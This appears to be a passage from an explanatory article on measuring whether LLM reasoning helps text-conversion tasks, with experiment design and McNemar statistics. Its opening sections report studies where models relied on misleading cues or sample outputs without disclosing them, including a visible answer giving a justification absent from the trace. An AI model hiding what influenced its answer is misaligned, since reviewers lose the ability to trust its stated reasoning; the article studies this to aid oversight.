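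Some influences on the output also need no written steps, even when the rest of the task needs them. GPT-4 had to write out the letters of a rare shift, yet its final answers were still biased towards common words, and this bias did not appear in any step. METR expects reasoning to be least informative about simple influences like this.

METR's setup was also artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so the researchers used a prompt that pushed the models to solve the clue instead of the problem. Models that mention a clue when told to use it might not mention it when they use it unprompted. Newer models may also be able to do more work without writing out the steps, so fewer tasks would require written steps.

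A reader may be able to detect a shortcut that the model never mentions. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the reasoning but not the clue. o3 recognised 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not. Typical signs were calculations unrelated to the problem and answers that the reasoning had not derived. In a transformation, the equivalent sign is a written state that doesn't follow from the one before, and a program can check for this. There would be no such sign if the model copied a correct output from the prompt and wrote correct steps around it.

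### Traces, summaries and visible answers

Most of these tests covered the reasoning trace, but the user may see only the text after it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models gave an answer matching a misleading cue. The comparison relied on keywords such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
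|---|---|
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of trace-only cases ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. The keywords are crude, since "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons and a paraphrase can contain none of the listed words. Traces are also much longer than answers, so they have more chances to match.

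Many of the answers that didn't mention the cue were a single letter, so they contained no explanation in which the model could have mentioned it. A transformation also comes without an explanation when the prompt asks only for the output. It is more worrying when the visible answer includes an explanation that omits the cue. On a medical question, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that the evidence favoured another option, but its visible answer supported the cued option with a biological argument that was not in the trace. Similarly, the steps a model writes after thinking can present a tidy derivation of an output that it took from a sample.

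When a provider hides the trace, hint tests have to judge the summary instead, and their results aren't comparable with rates from full traces. Many Claude models omit even the summary by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a trace mentions the cue with probability t, and the summary keeps the mention with probability s, the observed disclosure rate is

t × s.

If 30% of summaries mention the cue, it could be that 30% of traces mention it and the summaries always keep the mention, or that 60% do and the summaries drop half of the mentions. An outside tester can't tell which. A mention in the summary is fairly good evidence that the trace contained one, but a missing mention is weak evidence that it didn't.

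Someone who sees only a summary can still delete the leftover "Expected" line and rerun the record several times. If the date consistently changes from March to July, the line was influencing the output, whether or not the text mentioned it.

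## How should one measure the benefit on one's own task?

Whether reasoning helps depends on the model, the rules and the inputs, so published results rarely show whether it will help with a particular transformation. A small experiment often can, by running one model on the same inputs with direct answering, prompted steps and thinking mode, then checking whether a reviewer could rely on the written steps. The example here is a converter for records such as "smith, JOHN; 3/7/2026".

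### Generating the inputs

An ordinary program should apply the rules, because it supplies both the correct output and every intermediate state:

```
def solve(text, rules):
    states = []
    for rule in rules:
        text = rule(text)
        states.append(text)
    return states        # the last state is the correct output
```

Someone should check this program by hand on a few dozen records, since a mistake in it would distort the scores in every condition.

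The test needs four kinds of name: common, rare, misspelled (such as "JONH") and random letters. The random strings rule out guessing and should be as long as the real names, as in the tests by Larni and colleagues, so that length can't explain a difference in results. Each input contains one record or twenty, and the prompt gives one to five rules. Five items for each combination makes 4 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 200 items. Five items are too few to judge a single combination, but there are 50 for each kind of name and 40 for each number of rules. Some records should already satisfy a rule, to test whether the model leaves them alone.

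Newly generated test items prevent the model from recalling answers to a published test. The experimenter should write and adjust the prompts on a separate set of items, because a prompt tuned on the test items will look better than it is.

Each item should have its own text. If the same record appeared under five sets of rules, the five results would tend to be correlated, and 200 items would carry less information than 200 items with separate texts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for groups of related items tripled the standard error (the typical size of the random error in a score) on one reading test.

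### Three conditions

| Condition | Last instruction in the prompt | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Write only one line, beginning with "Output:" | Off |
| Prompted steps | Write all the records after each rule, then the line beginning with "Output:" | Off |
| Thinking mode | Write only one line, beginning with "Output:" | On |

If the output has twenty records, a fixed symbol can separate them on the output line. The rules, answer marker and sampling temperature stay the same across conditions. Any demonstrations should also use the same records across conditions, with steps added only in the prompted-steps condition.

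Some models have no setting that turns reasoning off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash for its "instant" condition, but notes that the model still reasons a little at that setting. An experiment on such a model compares less thinking with more, and the number of reasoning tokens in each reply shows the size of the difference.

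### Unreadable and unfinished replies

A script should sort the replies into four groups: right, wrong, unreadable, and cut off by the token limit. The last two count as wrong in the main score because the next program can't use them. Also counting them separately shows whether reasoning improved the conversion or only the formatting.

The scorer itself needs testing. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, gave a scorer correct mathematics answers with six cosmetic variations, such as an extra full stop, and confirmed that it accepted all of them. For an exact transformation, the test should also check that the scorer rejects outputs with one wrong character or an extra space.

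A tight token limit can make reasoning look useless. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave Qwen3-8B at most 512 tokens for each school mathematics problem, including any reasoning. It scored 93.1% with thinking off and 56.9% with thinking on. If F is the share of traces that finish within the limit, then

accuracy = F × accuracy when finished + (1 − F) × accuracy when cut off.

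Only 37.4% of the traces finished. Replies with finished traces were 99.0% correct and the others 31.8%, so overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. The problems the model finished quickly were probably easier, so the 99.0% likely overstates what it would score with unlimited space. Thinking mode caught up at a limit of 2,048 tokens. The converter's limit should be high enough that almost every reply finishes, unless the real system will also have a tight limit.

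### When the direct condition reasons anyway

In 16 of 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues reviewed, the model was free to reason in the condition meant to measure direct answers. The wording of the request made a large difference to reply length. On school mathematics, every reply ran past 16 tokens when the prompt had no instruction about showing work, but far fewer did under the strict instruction described earlier.

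Reply length is a poor test of whether a model wrote out steps for a text conversion, because the correct output can itself be long. A script can remove the output line and check whether any text remains. The share of replies with no remaining text should be reported alongside the accuracy score.

The experimenter can also begin the reply with "Output:" where the provider allows it, and stop the model at the end of the line. Forcing the answer this way makes the baseline more stable. In experiments by Ariel and colleagues, average accuracy with forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings of the request. But forcing can change more than the amount of reasoning. When Lei and colleagues began the answers for four models, average accuracy on open-ended mathematics fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. Some replies still put reasoning inside the answer box, or gave one answer and then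 a different one.

If the real system will use an ordinary request for the output alone, the baseline should too, even if the model sometimes reasons. A forced answer is a better baseline for estimating what visible reasoning adds. Running both is safer because the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Ariel and colleagues found that five solved examples lowered average accuracy on school mathematics by 5.67 points with requested answers and raised it by 2.87 points with forced answers.

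### Giving direct answering the same computation

Suppose a direct answer averages 40 tokens and a reply with steps averages 240. For the same number of generated tokens, the model could give six direct answers, and a script could choose the most common one. If the replies with steps are still more accurate, the gain doesn't come only from generating more tokens. For inputs of twenty records, the script should choose the most common answer for each record separately, since the six full outputs may all differ.

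*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared elaborate prompting methods, such as having copies of a model debate, with a simple vote over several chains of thought, and found that the vote regularly did better when budgets were equal. Mirzaei repeated the comparison with statistical tests on three Qwen2.5 models. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than a vote with the same budget, and in ten the method was reliably worse. Voting alone raised the smallest model's accuracy on school mathematics from 70.1% with one sample to 80.9% with 16. Both studies voted over chains of thought, so they support comparing methods at equal budgets but don't show how well a vote over direct answers would do.

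Such a vote can be a weak baseline. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025), voting over the direct solutions of a small model trained on number puzzles scored about the same as a single solution. If all six answers contain the same mistake, the vote repeats it, so the experimenter should report how often the six answers differ. Voting also gives the model six short computations instead of one long one, so it can't replace the dependent steps that a long list of swaps requires. Comparing the steps with a vote tests whether they are a good use of tokens, but not why they help.

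Voting needs some randomness, or all six answers will be nearly identical. Using the same temperature in every condition keeps an effect of temperature from being mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

### Comparing the same items

Suppose the experiment gives these invented results for direct answering and prompted steps:

| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer after steps right | 120 | 25 |
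| Answer after steps wrong | 9 | 46 |

Accuracy is 72.5% with steps and 64.5% without them. The two conditions disagree on 34 of the 200 items, of which 25 are correct only with steps and 9 only without. These 34 items account for the whole gain of 8 percentage points, (25 − 9) / 200 = 0.08, because the other 166 add the same amount to both scores. If the two conditions were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and about 17 would favour each.

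McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that. With b items that only reasoning gets right and c that only direct answering gets right, the version with a continuity correction is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (|25 − 9| − 1)² / 34 = 225 / 34 ≈ 6.6.

Subtracting 1 corrects for comparing whole-number counts with a smooth reference curve. The p-value is about 0.01, so equally good conditions would produce a split this uneven about once in 100 experiments. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to compare language models, and to compare two ways of scoring them, on the same test items.

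The same gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many items disagree:

| Only reasoning right | Only direct answering right | Gain | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 8 points | 14.1 | 0.0002 |
| 25 | 9 | 8 points | 6.6 | 0.01 |
| 58 | 42 | 8 points | 2.3 | 0.13 |

Pairing the items also makes the estimate more precise. For the middle row, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain is 2.4 to 13.6 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different items would widen the interval to between −1.1 and 17.1 points, a range that includes zero.

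With few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer than the smooth curve. The library *evalci* (2026) switches to one when there are fewer than 25. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer a variant called mid-p because the exact test is too cautious. Here the exact p-value is 0.009 and the mid-p value is 0.006, so the choice doesn't matter. Comparing all three conditions takes three tests, which raises the chance of a false alarm. The Holm correction, which Mirzaei used, multiplies the smallest p-value by three. If the smallest is the 0.01, it becomes 0.03.

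A small experiment can also miss a real gain. Mirzaei's comparisons on 150 questions could typically detect differences of five or six points, so a measured gain of three points in a test of that size could mean either no effect or a useful one.

### Reading the disagreements

Someone should read all 34 disagreements, because the test doesn't show what caused them. Suppose that in six of the 25 items that favour reasoning, the only error in the direct output was an extra full stop at the end, which a script could remove. Those six items would then count as right in both conditions, leaving a split of 19 to 9 (χ² = 81 / 28 ≈ 2.9, p ≈ 0.09). Most of the remaining gain might come from records with several rules, which would be a reason to ask for steps only on those. The nine losses might be names that the model "corrected" while copying them from one step to the next.

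An experimenter who changes the scoring must rescore all 200 items in every condition, and should confirm the result on a fresh set of items. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the scoring until their preferred condition wins.

Some disagreements are only variation from run to run. Running direct answering twice and comparing the results helps show how many, much like the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If the two runs disagree on 30 items, many of the 34 disagreements are probably chance variation too.

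Repeated runs reduce this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. Two typical models have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically distinguishable when the analysis ignores pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many runs. But 200 items answered four times are still 200 items, not 800. The analysis should first average the runs for each item and then take the difference dᵢ between the two conditions. McNemar's test no longer applies to these fractions, but the standard error of the average difference is

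SE = √(variance of dᵢ / 200),

and a difference of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance.

### Auditing the steps

The reference program has already produced every intermediate state, so a script can grade the steps as well as the output. The steps count as correct only if every state is correct. Each combination of correct or incorrect steps with a correct or incorrect output has a different consequence for a reviewer who reads the steps to decide whether to accept the output.

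| Steps | Output | What it means for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accepting the output is correct, although the steps may not have produced it. |
| Right | Wrong | The steps look sound, so the reviewer may accept a bad output. A script should compare the output with the last state. |
| Wrong | Right | The reviewer may reject or "repair" a good output. The model got it by some other route or recovered from a mistake, and may not do so on unusual inputs. |
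| Wrong | Wrong | The steps warn the reviewer, and the first wrong state is the place to start looking. |

Two prompts with the same accuracy can differ greatly in this table. In these invented results, both get 160 of 200 outputs right:

| Steps and output | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 156 | 110 |
| Steps right, output wrong | 4 | 28 |
| Steps wrong, output right | 4 | 50 |
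| Both wrong | 36 | 12 |

Suppose the reviewer accepts an output whenever its steps are right. With prompt A, the reviewer accepts 160 outputs, of which 4 are wrong (2.5%). With prompt B, the reviewer accepts 138, of which 28 are wrong (20%). Prompt B's error rate was already 20% before the review, so the review did not lower it, and it also rejected 50 good outputs. Prompt A is clearly better when a reviewer checks the steps. If nobody will read them, the cheaper prompt is preferable, since the two are equally accurate.

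Using the last written state instead of the final line would correct 28 of prompt B's outputs but could make up to 50 correct ones wrong. The better choice may depend on the kind of text, as in the GPT-4 cipher experiments, so the audit should report results for common names and random letters separately.

To check whether the model used the steps it stated, the experimenter can corrupt an intermediate state in a few dozen replies, as described earlier. In thinking mode, this check covers only the text that the provider returns.

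### What to record

To repeat the test, another person needs the exact model version, the date, the provider, the full prompts, the thinking setting, the temperature and the token limits. The code for the generator, reference program and scorer should also be available, along with the generator's random seed, the 200 inputs and their correct states.

The raw replies are worth keeping, including any opening the experimenter wrote for the model. Mirzaei saved every reply and rescored it from the saved text, so a reader who disagrees with the scorer can use a different one without paying for new replies. A table with one row per item and run should list the condition, the outcome, the number of output and reasoning tokens, whether the reply contained extra text, and whether each state was right. The report should give the two counts of disagreements and the accuracy scores, since readers can't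 compute McNemar's test from 72.5% and 64.5% alone.
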